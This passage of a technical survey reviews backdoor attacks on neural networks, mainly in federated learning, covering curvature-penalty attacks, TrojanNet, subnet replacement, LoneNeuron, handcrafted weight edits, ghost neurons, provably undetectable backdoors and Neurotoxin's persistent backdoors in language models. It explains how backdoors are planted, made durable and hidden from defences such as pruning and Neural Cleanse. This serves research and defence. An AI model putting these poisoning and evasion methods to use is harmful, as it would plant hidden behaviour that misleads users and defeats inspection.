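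How quickly a backdoor fades depends on its trigger and on when it is injected. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a trigger made of common words, such as "like driving", faded faster than an unusual one, presumably because honest clients' text contained those words, but it still worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors injected very early in training disappeared quickly, while those injected near convergence tended to last. On images, the backdoor's success rate dropped after the injection and then rose again before its long decline, so a measurement taken a few rounds after an attack can be misleading.

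Wen and colleagues tested forgetting over a longer period, with an attacker that took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random. When the attacker just enlarged its updates as far as clipping allowed, the backdoor worked 20% of the time by the end of training. When it used their own attack, which plans for later honest updates, the backdoor worked 60% of the time. According to *Chameleon* (2023), honest training will eventually erase any backdoor after the attacker leaves, however strong the attack was.

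Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which reduces forgetting by slowing learning in the weights an earlier task depends on. It does not transfer directly to federated learning, because whoever does the later training has to apply it, and honest clients have no reason to protect a backdoor they don't know about. The attacker can only choose which weights to change before leaving. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried adding elastic weight consolidation to the attacker's training, and report in a single sentence that it did not improve their results. That failure is relevant to Zhou and colleagues' attack, which uses nearly the same formula.

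### Predicting the cost of a change

The formula comes from a standard approximation in calculus. Let L be the main-task loss and let Δᵢ be the change in weight i. For small changes, the loss rises by

Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢΔᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ + smaller terms

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and hᵢ is the curvature, the same second derivative that an earlier formula called Hⱼⱼ. The term hᵢⱼ describes how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another.

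Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used this expansion to decide which weights they could delete from a network that read handwritten postcodes. They simplified it by making three assumptions:

- Training has converged, so every slope gᵢ is zero and the first sum disappears.
- The weights do not interact, so the sum over pairs disappears.
- The changes are small enough to ignore the remaining terms.

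This leaves the earlier formula, summed over all the weights:

rise in loss ≈ ½ Σᵢ hᵢΔᵢ²

Suppose two weights have curvatures of 10 and 0.01, and each changes by 0.5. The first change raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25, and the second by ½ × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.00125, a thousand times less. Changing the second weight is therefore the better way to store something in the network without disturbing the main task.

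Le Cun and colleagues predicted that deleting a weight of size θ, which changes it by −θ, would raise the error by ½hθ². They deleted the weights with the smallest predicted increases first and compared the predicted error with the real one. In a network with 2,578 adjustable weights, the two agreed well until they had deleted about 800, or 30%. Beyond that, the real error grew faster than predicted because interactions and higher-order terms were no longer negligible. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights while performance stayed almost the same.

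Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the same quantity to protect important weights. While a network learns a new task, they minimise

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, λ sets the importance of the old task, and Fᵢ is an estimate of the curvature that needs only first derivatives. Each weight behaves as if a spring held it at its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. They tried this on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way. With springs of equal stiffness, the network kept the old task fairly well but had too little spare capacity to learn the new one. With stiffness set by curvature, it learned the new tasks and kept the old ones.

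### Steering a backdoor into flat weights

Zhou and colleagues treat the main task as the old task and the malicious one as the new. When their attacker trains on poisoned samples, it minimises

L_A(θ) + ρ₂ Σᵢ hᵢ(Δθᵢ)²

Here L_A is the loss on the poisoned samples, Δθᵢ is the change in weight i, and ρ₂ is the penalty strength, which absorbs the factor of ½. The attacker calculates each hᵢ from its own clean data.

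For example, suppose that learning the malicious task requires two weights to change by a total of 1, and that any split of the change between them works equally well. With curvatures of 10 and 0.01, the penalty is smallest when the first weight changes by about 0.001 and the second by about 0.999. The main-task loss then rises by about 0.005, compared with about 1.25 if each weight changed by 0.5.

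Zhou and colleagues describe injecting "poisoning neurons" into a network's "redundant space". Since each hᵢ belongs to one weight, a neuron here means a single weight. The formula penalizes changes to some weights more than changes to others, but it does not select or connect the parts of the adversarial path that they say the attacker forms from these neurons. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues classes the attack as partial poisoning, in contrast to model replacement, which alters the whole model. The difference is one of degree, because even the most heavily penalized weight may change if the attacker gains enough from it.

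They also motivate their method with one measure of spare capacity and implement it with another. They observe that most weights hardly change during training once a model has converged, but they select spare weights by curvature. The two measures can disagree, for example about a weight that has already reached its right value.

The complete attack combines this penalty with the two earlier methods. The attacker alternates between batches of clean and poisoned samples, as in the attack of Bhagoji and colleagues. On the clean batches, another penalty keeps the attacker's update similar to an honest one, which the attacker estimates from the change in the shared model. Before sending the update, the attacker scales up the malicious part to offset the averaging. The step sizes listed in the paper imply a scaling factor of 250 in one experiment and 20 in the other.

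| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | handwritten digits | small colour photographs |
| Network | LeNet | ResNet |
| Clients per round | 10 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| Poisoned samples | 100 | 100 |
| Passes over the local data per round | 5 | 10 |
| Enlargement of the malicious part | 250 | 20 |

In one set of tests, the attacker behaved honestly until round 10 or round 240, then attacked in every round. On CIFAR-10, its success rate exceeded 90%, higher than that of model replacement. In another set, the attacker sent a single malicious update. The success rate then fell more slowly than with model replacement, and main-task accuracy stayed higher.

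Zhou and colleagues also tested two defences against the repeated attack. With norm clipping, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the digits. Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, rejected the malicious update in some rounds, but the effect of earlier malicious updates lasted until the server next accepted one. They did not test pruning, and it is unclear how much of this attack Fine-Pruning would remove, because weights with low curvature need not belong to units with low activation.

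### Why flat weights might keep a backdoor

The penalty protects the main task from the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues also expect it to protect the backdoor from later honest training, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Suppose a weight sits at its best value for the main task, and the attacker moves it by Δ. The slope of the main-task loss at the new position is about hΔ. An honest client with a training step size of η therefore moves the weight back by ηhΔ in one step, leaving

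(1 − ηh) Δ

With Δ = 0.5, η = 0.01 and a curvature of 10, each step removes a tenth of the remaining change, leaving 0.0026 after 50 steps. If the curvature is 0.01 instead, each step removes a ten-thousandth, leaving 0.4975. Honest training hardly corrects the low-curvature weight because the change there barely affects the honest clients' loss.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, derived the same result for a whole model in a federation. They define δₜ as the difference that past attacks have made to the shared model's weights by round t. If no attacker takes part in that round and each client trains for one step, then approximately

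δₜ = average over clients of (I − ηHₖ) δₜ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix and Hₖ is the full matrix of second derivatives for client k. If the loss of every client is completely flat in the direction of δ, then Hₖδ = 0 and the attack's effect never shrinks. On this account, the forgetting that *Chameleon* calls inevitable has an exception. Real networks probably don't allow a permanent one, because the curvature itself changes as other weights move. In the toy example, the trigger's score could drift below the threshold even though the backdoor's own weights stayed the same.

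Sun and colleagues checked the theory on Fashion-MNIST with an attack like that of Bhagoji and colleagues, in which half the clients were malicious during attack rounds. They measured the size of Hδ after each of ten attacks. It was 3.56 after the first and no more than 0.07 after the others, although nothing in the attack pushed δ towards flat directions. When they added a penalty to push it that way, the first value fell to 1.06 and the others to zero (to two decimal places). An ordinary attack may therefore end up mostly in flat directions without a curvature penalty, which would leave little for the penalty to add. But more than 60% of the entries of H were zero in most training steps, so a random change might also have given a low value.

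A defence based on the theory provides better evidence. Honest clients add random noise during training, but only to weights where the curvature appears to be low. When data was evenly distributed among clients, this removed the attack's effect within one round and reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points. When data was uneven, it took up to five rounds. Adding noise to all the weights did not work as quickly for the same loss of accuracy. If the attack's lasting effect had depended on other weights, noise in the low-curvature ones should not have removed it so easily.

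They also found that an attack on ten chosen images was easier to remove than an attack on one. They suggest this is because the ten-image attack needs more of the network's capacity. The attacks had no triggers, but the derivation does not depend on the attacker's goal.

### How far the experiments support the claim

The theory predicts that the curvature penalty reduces harm to the main task. Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeating their attack without the penalty (ρ₂ = 0), and main-task accuracy was higher. They explain that the penalty harms the main task because it tends to change weights that are unimportant to that task. But if those weights really were unimportant, changing them would do little harm.

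The attacker could misjudge which weights are unimportant. It measures curvature on its own data, and when client data are uneven, a weight with low curvature for one client may matter for classes that client rarely sees. The curvature estimate can also understate how much some directions matter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to networks that played Atari games, only in directions that should have had no effect according to their curvature estimate. This noise did as much harm as noise that was simply made smaller in the important weights.

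Repeated attacks add a further problem because the formula penalises the change made in each round, not the total. If a weight with curvature 0.01 moves by 0.5 in the same direction in ten successive rounds, the ten separate estimates of the rise in loss add up to 0.0125. Applying the same approximation to the total change of 5 gives 0.125, ten times as much.

The formula also assumes that the shared model is near a minimum. Some of the attacks began at round 10, when this was unlikely, especially on CIFAR-10. Away from a minimum, the slope terms are not zero and some second derivatives can be negative, which makes the penalty reward large changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the estimate Fᵢ, which is never negative, but Zhou and colleagues use the second derivatives themselves and do not discuss the problem.

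The evidence on forgetting has a different weakness. They compare the single-update attack with model replacement, but describe no single-update test of their attack without the penalty. The two attacks also differ in how the model is trained and in what is enlarged, and any of these differences could have slowed the forgetting. For CIFAR-10, they appear to have doubled the usual enlargement in this test, and a stronger injection might well last longer wherever it sits in the network.

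It is also unclear whether the attacks were learning comparable tasks. Zhou and colleagues added a pattern of pixels to the images for model replacement, but they define their own poisoned set as images with the target label attached and mention no pattern. They say the success rate applies to that set. If that set is the 100 images used in training, the attack may have memorised them without learning a trigger that works on new images.

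Most of these results appear only as plots, without a table of success rates by round or any measure of variation between runs. A reader can see that one curve falls more slowly than another, but not how many extra rounds the penalty adds.

Zhou and colleagues also assumed that the server would select the attacker in every round, giving it far more opportunities than it could normally expect. If the server chooses 10 of 50 clients at random, a particular client has a one-in-five chance of being chosen in each round and about a one-in-ten-million chance of being chosen ten times in a row. Wen and colleagues call uninterrupted participation unrealistic for federations of user devices. The assumption also affects the clipping result, because an attacker that returns in every round can build up a backdoor from many small updates. The single-update test assumes a more realistic level of participation.

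Wen and colleagues also list this attack among those designed only for an update's immediate effect, without accounting for what honest clients will do next. That is slightly unfair, because avoiding steep weights is a crude way of anticipating honest training. Their own method simulates several rounds of honest updates and chooses the malicious update that works best after them.

The attack also did not solve the problem of conspicuous updates. Zhou and colleagues compared the malicious client's changes with honest ones in the first four layers of the network, and three of the four looked different. The one similar layer contained most of the weights, so the difference nearly disappeared when they combined all the layers, but a server that examined each layer separately could have detected it.

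Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curvature takes a long time to compute and suggest that a server could exclude clients that respond late. This defence looks weak because the penalty uses only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. For a network of 2.7 million weights, the size of the image classifier that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, the full matrix would have about seven trillion entries, but the diagonal has only 2.7 million. Le Cun and colleagues had already shown that computing the diagonal takes about as much work as computing the ordinary slopes. *Beyond the False Trade-off* (2026), which uses the same kind of penalty to plant backdoors in image generators outside federated learning, estimates the curvature once from 512 clean prompts and stores it. An attacker in a federation can also avoid computing curvature by looking for weights that honest updates rarely change, as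 Zhang and colleagues did a year after the Zhou attack.

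## Malicious subnetworks built directly into a model, 2020 to 2024

Zhou and colleagues could only steer a backdoor towards weights that the main task hardly needs, because its final location still depended on training. Other researchers have chosen the location themselves, most of them by training a small trigger detector, or constructing one by hand, and inserting it into a working model. The mechanism is then easier to follow than in a model trained on poisoned data, because the units responsible can be identified. But most of these attacks need more access than a federated learning client has, and only the last of the five below targets federated learning.

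### A second network beside the first

Gu and colleagues had imagined adding a small network that detects the trigger and overrides the original network, but the extra units would be conspicuous. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) built such a network, TrojanNet, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*. The attack targets someone who buys or downloads a finished model and does not check its architecture.

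TrojanNet has four layers of eight units. Its only input is a patch of 4 × 4 pixels at a fixed position in the image. A trigger is a pattern of 5 black and 11 white pixels in that patch, which allows 4,368 triggers, and the attacker can assign each one to a different class. Tang and colleagues trained TrojanNet to recognise these patterns and to output zero for anything else, including random patches of ordinary photographs. Training uses neither the host model nor its data, so the same TrojanNet can be added to almost any image classifier.

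A final layer merges the answers of the two networks. If f is the host's list of class probabilities and g is TrojanNet's output, the merged scores are

0.7 g + 0.3 f

Suppose the host gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and the attacker's class 0.01. Without a trigger, g is zero and the scores are 0.285 and 0.003, so the model still picks the correct class. A trigger sets g to 1 for the attacker's class, which raises its score to 0.703, and the model picks that class instead. A last step rescales the scores so that the model's confidence on ordinary images doesn't look unusually low.

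The host's own weights stay the same, so accuracy on the main task drops only if TrojanNet reacts to an ordinary image. On four image tasks, accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points and the triggers always worked, even with a separate backdoor for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Backdoors trained from poisoned data interfered with one another, and on German road signs their success rate dropped from 97.4% with one backdoor to 52.3% with eight.

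Tang and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small pattern that sends every image to the same class. It found their other backdoors but not TrojanNet. The search follows the slope of the model's output with respect to the pixels, and TrojanNet's output barely changes with the pixels unless one of its patterns is present.

Other kinds of inspection work better on TrojanNet. Listing the model's layers reveals an extra branch running from 16 pixels straight to the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *LoneNeuron* that a detector that stimulates individual units also finds TrojanNet. They also showed people pairs of images, and the participants noticed the TrojanNet trigger about two thirds of the time.

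### Overwriting a chain of units

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the extra branch by overwriting part of the host. They call this the Subnet Replacement Attack. The attacker knows the host's architecture but not its weights, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a narrow chain, usually with one channel in each layer, to output 0 on ordinary images and a large number such as 20 on images with the trigger.
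2. Choose any chain of the same shape in the host and write the new weights over it.
3. Set to zero every connection between the chain and the rest of the host, in both directions, up to the last layer.
4. Connect the end of the chain to the attacker's class and to no other.

If s(x) is the chain's output on image x and x′ is the same image with the trigger, the first step minimises the average of

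s(x)² + λ (s(x′) − 20)²

where λ sets how much a missed trigger matters compared with a false alarm. Once trained, the same chain works in any model with that architecture.

The host loses one channel per layer, which matters more in narrow layers. Two adjacent layers of n channels have n² connections between them, and 2n − 1 of these touch the chain. The host therefore loses 0.4% of its connections when each layer has 512 channels, and 12% when each has 16.

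Qi and colleagues attacked ten separately trained models of each architecture on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they attacked one model of each architecture ten times, choosing a different chain at random each time. The median attack success rate was above 99% in every row of the table below.

| Images | Network | Median loss of accuracy (points) | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 (wide) | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.74 |
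| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 (wide) | 0.64 | 0.05 to 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 (narrower) | 3.45 | 1.36 to 65.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 (compact) | 9.37 | 5.85 to 19.30 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 (wide) | 1.28 | 0.58 to 4.06 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 (narrower) | 5.68 | 2.27 to 18.35 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 (compact) | 13.56 | 7.78 to 32.91 |

The paper's introduction cites a loss of 0.02 points on VGG-16, the best of the ten results. An earlier, shorter version of the work, *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), reports an average loss of 0.31 points with a slightly wider chain that took up less than 0.05% of the network.

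The ranges matter as much as the medians, because one ResNet-110 lost 65 points of accuracy and another lost 33, which any user would notice. Some channels are clearly much more important than others, and an attacker who doesn't know the weights cannot tell which ones. Knowing the weights would make the attack safer, but it was designed to work without that knowledge.

The chain can also harm the main task by reacting to ordinary images, and a chain this narrow can learn only simple triggers well. Qi and colleagues needed two channels per layer for a trigger that had to work when printed and photographed. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 6.2 points, and the backdoor worked on 21 of 28 test photographs.

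Even with simple triggers, the chain sometimes separated ordinary from triggered images less sharply than its training target called for. In one MobileNet-V2 chain, the two kinds of image produced outputs less than 0.1 apart. Qi and colleagues multiplied the output by 100 and subtracted a constant, so ordinary images contributed almost nothing. The toy ReLU unit used the same combination of a threshold and a large outgoing weight.

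Fine-Pruning failed against the attack. After heavy pruning and fine-tuning, the backdoor in a VGG-16 still worked 99% of the time, although accuracy on ordinary images had fallen from 92.4% to 70.5%. The same treatment completely removed a backdoor trained from poisoned data. Only the last unit of the chain has to be quiet on ordinary images, but Fine-Pruning looks for quiet units in an earlier layer.

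To make the replacement, the attacker needs write access to the device that stores the model, for example through malware. Comparing the file with a trusted copy would reveal the change, unless the malware alters the weights only as the model loads, which Qi and colleagues also demonstrated. Without a trusted copy, a defender could look for the cut connections, since a channel whose links to all the others are exactly zero is unusual in a trained network. This search should be easy, although Qi and colleagues do not report trying it.

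### One extra unit

Liu, Li and colleagues returned to adding a component, but theirs was a single ReLU unit that took seven lines of code. The unit sits just after the first convolutional layer, whose outputs represent simple features such as edges. The code selects 32 of these outputs and reads the sixth digit after the binary point in each. The unit activates only if all 32 digits match a pattern chosen by the attacker. It then adds a disturbance to the first layer's output that causes the later layers to predict the attacker's class.

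An ordinary image should match all 32 digits about once in 4.3 billion times. With only eight digits, the expected rate is one in 256, or about 39 in 10,000, and in tests between 37 and 40 images in 10,000 matched.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker searches for small pixel changes that produce the right digits. Changing the sixth digit alters an output by only 1/64, so the changes are practically invisible. In the user study, people judged 4.5% of the altered images to be different from the originals, compared with 4.3% of identical images.

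The attack worked every time on eight models and five image collections, with no loss of accuracy. It also worked on vision transformers, a newer type of image model. In a speech recogniser, it changed the intended word only about 75% of the time. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute this to having trained the unit less thoroughly there.

LoneNeuron and TrojanNet add their own capacity to a network and take none from the main task, so performance on that task does not drop. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how much spare capacity an existing network has.

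"One neuron" also understates the change to the model. The unit adds 313 weights to the road-sign model and 5,267 to AlexNet, and ordinary code outside the unit extracts the binary digits, which is an unusual operation in an image classifier. An anonymous reviewer of the paper noted that the unexplained numbers in that line of code might worry a reader, and the paper suggests ways to avoid them. Seven practitioners who saw the code thought it looked normal.

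Many users do not read the source code of models they obtain from others. In a survey with 400 responses, 45% of machine-learning researchers, 22% of practitioners and 55% of security researchers said they did.

The backdoor survives if only the last layers are retrained, but retraining the whole network changes the first layer's outputs. Images prepared for the old version then no longer activate the unit. In federated learning this would happen in every round, but an attacker with the current weights could presumably prepare new images for each version.

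### Editing weights by hand

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edit the weights of a finished model without adding units or training it further. They first look for spare units by setting each unit to zero in turn, measuring accuracy on about 100 images, and selecting the units whose removal doesn't affect accuracy. About 90% of the filters they examined could be individually set to zero with accuracy falling by less than five percentage points.

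Some of these spare units react slightly differently when the trigger is present. Hong and colleagues pick the ones with the largest difference and increase their incoming weights until ordinary and triggered images produce clearly different outputs. They then lower each unit's bias until its output on ordinary images is about zero, and strengthen its connection to the attacker's class. In convolutional layers, they also replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond strongly wherever that pattern appears.

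The result has the same structure as the toy unit described earlier, but it is built from parts of a real network. After five passes of fine-tuning, the backdoors still worked between 88% and 100% of the time.

Before any defence, these attacks worked at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by up to about three points. In one comparison, the attacker needed 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do as well.

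Hong and colleagues expected Fine-Pruning to fail because they had avoided filters with low activation. Attack success did stay at 81% or more when the defender accepted a five-point loss of accuracy. Handcrafted backdoors survived better than those made by poisoning on photographs of house numbers, by 9 to 27 points, but worse on CIFAR-10, by 5 to 17 points.

The attacker needs full access to the weights, which a company that supplies trained models would have. An inspector would find the expected architecture and no obvious outliers, because Hong and colleagues kept the new weights within the range already present in each layer. Comparing the model with a trusted copy of the original would still expose the edits, but a customer who outsourced the training has no such copy.

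### Ghost neurons in a federation

*Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes an attack on a federation that learns to identify people by their voices. In each round the server selects 10 of 3,000 clients, one of them malicious. Without altering any recordings, the attacker picks 1 to 50 existing units, which Xu and colleagues call ghost neurons, and a value for them, such as 0.5.

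The malicious client trains normally for two rounds out of three. In the third, it sets the chosen units to 0.5 for every recording and labels all the recordings with the name of the person the attacker wants the model to identify. The model learns to output that name whenever those units are at 0.5.

Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 100% with any number of ghost neurons from 1 to 50. This rate counts only cases in which the backdoor has already activated, so it is not comparable with the other success rates in the literature. The backdoor activates when an ordinary recording happens to give the units the right value, which occurred for 0.13% to 0.85% of inputs, depending on the model and the data. The attacker cannot trigger it by adding a pattern to a recording.

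At a success rate of 0.14% per attempt, an attacker who wanted to be mistaken for a bank's director would need about 500 attempts to have an even chance, assuming the attempts are independent.

The result for many units is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues calculate the chance that several ghost neurons activate together by multiplying their separate chances. If one unit has the right value once in 1,000 inputs, two have it once in a million, and 50 practically never do. This assumes that the units are independent, which neighbouring units may not be. Even so, it seems likely that the tests with many units set the values artificially, as the training did. The paper gives activation rates but not the number of units that produced them.

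Using more ghost neurons made the model learn the backdoor faster. Ghost neurons worked best in the hidden layer nearest the output, and those farther from it had less influence on the answer. When the attacker divided 50 ghost neurons among three layers, the model took longer to learn the backdoor, but it eventually worked.

Scattering the units within one layer was more damaging. With recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, splitting 50 units into a few blocks made little difference, but choosing them at random prevented the model from learning the backdoor reliably. With TIMIT, a smaller collection, the backdoor failed even when the units were split into blocks.

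Xu and colleagues suggest that scattered units make the link to the target label harder to learn. This is puzzling if the layer is fully connected, because the units in such a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so unit 1 is no closer to unit 2 than to unit 2,000. The effect may come from an implementation detail or from variation between runs.

Three aggregation rules stopped the attack: Krum and its variant Multi-Krum, which left out the malicious update, and taking the median of each weight. Adding noise, trimming extreme values and removing unusually large changes only weakened the backdoor. A defender could also check the model's mistakes, because the backdoor produces the same wrong speaker label each time it is activated.

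### What the attacks change, and what fits into an update

| Attack | What activates it | Access needed | Loss of accuracy | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNet | a black-and-white patch at a fixed position | the model's architecture | 0 to 0.1 points | an extra branch in the architecture and code |
| Subnet replacement | a chosen pattern | write access to the weights, knowledge of the architecture | median 0.2 to 13.6 points | changed weights, many exactly zero |
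| LoneNeuron | 32 matching binary digits | the model's code and weights | none | seven extra lines of code and one extra unit |
| Handcrafted weights | a chosen pattern | all the weights, 50 to 250 images | up to about 3 points | changed weights of ordinary size |
| Ghost neurons | a chosen value arising by chance | one client's training | small, shown only in plots | an unusual update, repeated errors naming one person |

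In federated learning, the server fixes the model's architecture, and each client sends back weights for it. A client that used TrojanNet or LoneNeuron would return too many weights for the server to average with those from other clients. These two attacks therefore threaten a federation only if someone tampers with the model's code before it reaches the clients.

An attacker could send subnet replacement or handcrafted edits as a federated learning update, but neither group tested this. Averaging would weaken both attacks. If one of ten clients sets a connection to zero and the others leave it unchanged, the connection keeps 90% of its strength, so the malicious chain of neurons is not cut off from the rest of the network. The attacker would have to enlarge the update, as in model replacement, or take part in many rounds.

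Later honest training would probably also rebuild some of the cut connections, because parts of the chain are active on ordinary images. Hong and colleagues' silent units should withstand honest training better, for the same reason the toy unit does. Later attacks on language models target idle experts, which are whole subnetworks that ordinary text seldom uses, so these attacks don't need to cut any connections.

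### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can find every handcrafted backdoor. They argue by analogy with checking a compiled program for hidden malicious functions, which no automatic tool can do in general. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two more precise results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

The first applies to any model and uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key cannot produce such an input, so no feasible amount of testing will reveal a difference from the honest model. LoneNeuron's 32-digit pattern works similarly but is much less secure, because it is stored in the model and anyone who understands the unit can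 read it.

This result assumes that forging signatures is infeasible and that the tester can only submit inputs and observe answers. Someone who opens the model could discover the backdoor by finding the part that checks signatures. In federated learning, any selected client could do this.

In the second result, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even when the defender has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof again relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

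The second proof, however, covers only certain algorithms that learn over random features. In these models, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training only determines how to combine that layer's outputs. The proof does not cover the convolutional networks and transformers discussed here, because all their layers are normally trained. The paper calls the result a proof of concept. An ordinary malicious client also would not control the necessary randomness, since the server usually chooses the model's starting weights.

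A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor they cannot detect, because they can prune or retrain a model without first establishing that it has one. Undetectability alone does not imply that pruning or retraining will fail.

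## Backdoors in weights that honest clients rarely change, 2022 to 2024

Zhou and colleagues used curvature to find weights that matter little to the main task. An attacker who mainly wants the backdoor to last can instead look for weights that honest clients are unlikely to change.

Zhang and colleagues' 2022 attack, Neurotoxin, puts its backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes, because honest clients' updates can reverse the attacker's changes in every round the attacker misses. Most weights hardly change in an honest update, so the attacker has plenty to choose from.

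### Leaving out the busiest weights

In each round of the attack, the malicious client works through these steps:

1. It subtracts the previous shared model from the current one. The result is the last round's combined update, which serves as a forecast of the next one.
2. It ranks the weights by how much they changed and marks the top k%, for example 5%.
3. It trains on poisoned data, but sets the slope to zero for every marked weight, so that only the unmarked ones change.
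4. It sends the update to the server, keeping it within the server's size limit.

Marking the weights and blocking their training is the only addition to an ordinary attack, and takes one extra line in the algorithm.

Suppose a model has ten weights and the attacker excludes the busiest 20%.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last combined update | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
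| Change the attacker wants | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Change after exclusion | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

Weights 1 and 4 account for almost 99% of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker does not change them. If the next honest update resembles the last one, it will add about 0.90 to weight 1, which would have more than reversed a change of −0.40. It will change weight 5 by only about 0.01, so nearly all of the attacker's −0.30 will remain. The backdoor takes longer to learn because the attacker can use only eight of the ten weights.

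Neurotoxin's forecast can't distinguish in advance between a useless weight and an important one that has already reached its best value, because neither moves. Honest clients will push the important weight back once the attacker shifts it. The attacker may notice this correction in the next combined update and exclude the weight then, but only if they can take part in another round.

### How long the backdoors lasted

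Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's durability by its "lifespan", the number of rounds after the attacker leaves for which the backdoor works more than a set share of the time, usually 50%. Their text and formula differ slightly, because the text counts to the round in which the success rate first drops below the threshold and the formula counts to the last round in which it is above. If the success rates in the four rounds after an attack are 60%, 45%, 55% and 40%, the lifespan is 2 by the text and 3 by the formula.

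The main Neurotoxin experiment trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of language model, to predict the next word in Reddit comments. The server picked ten of 8,000 clients in each round and clipped large updates. The attacker controlled one of the ten for 40 consecutive rounds and taught the model to complete phrases such as "People in Athens are" with an insult. After the attack ended, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% within 11 rounds, while a Neurotoxin backdoor's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds.

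The experiments covered ten tasks. Some of the backdoors used inputs common in honest clients' data, and others used rare inputs, such as photographs of one airline's planes labelled as trucks.

| Data | Model | Backdoor inputs | Lifespan, ordinary attack and Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | LSTM | common | 11 and 67 rounds |
| Reddit comments | GPT-2 | common | no significant gain |
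| Sentiment140 (tweets) | LSTM | common | about doubled |
| IMDB (film reviews) | LSTM | common | little gain |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet18 | rare | about doubled |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | common | 116 and 279 rounds |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | ResNet18 | rare | not measurable, because the backdoor faded too slowly |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | common | 943 and 1,723 rounds |
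| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet | rare | not measurable, because Neurotoxin's backdoor outlasted the test |
| EMNIST (digits and letters) | ResNet9 | rare | marginal gain |

The Reddit result is the most striking of these, but a doubling is more typical. Neurotoxin helped most when honest training would have erased an ordinary backdoor quickly. When Zhang and colleagues shortened a three-word trigger to a single common word, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 32, while Neurotoxin's hardly changed (123 and 122). Neurotoxin helps less when few honest clients have data that conflict with the backdoor, because their training overwrites less of it.

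A longer attack can also make the choice of weights less important. With a trigger about roads in particular places, the ordinary backdoor had a lifespan of 18 after 40 rounds of attack, and Neurotoxin had a lifespan of 54. After 100 rounds, the lifespans were 159 and 173.

GPT-2, a much larger language model than the LSTM, kept even ordinary backdoors for a long time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its greater capacity. They may be right, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the attack on GPT-2 began in round 0 of federated training and the attack on the LSTM began in round 2,000.

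Their attacker would need to control about 800 of the 8,000 clients to get, on average, one of the ten places in each round. They still describe it as weak because it contributed only 40 of about 22,000 updates. The backdoor also outlasted the ordinary attack when the attacker took part only in every other round, with a lifespan of 51 compared with 11.

### Only a small excluded share helps

The most informative experiment about spare capacity varied the share of weights that the attacker left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues attacked the Reddit model for 80 rounds with each of three sets of triggers. The table gives the backdoors' lifespans in rounds.

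| Share of weights excluded | Nationality triggers | Skin-colour triggers | Road triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary attack) | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 3% | 122 | 187 | 292 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
| 35% | 40 | 1 | 11 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

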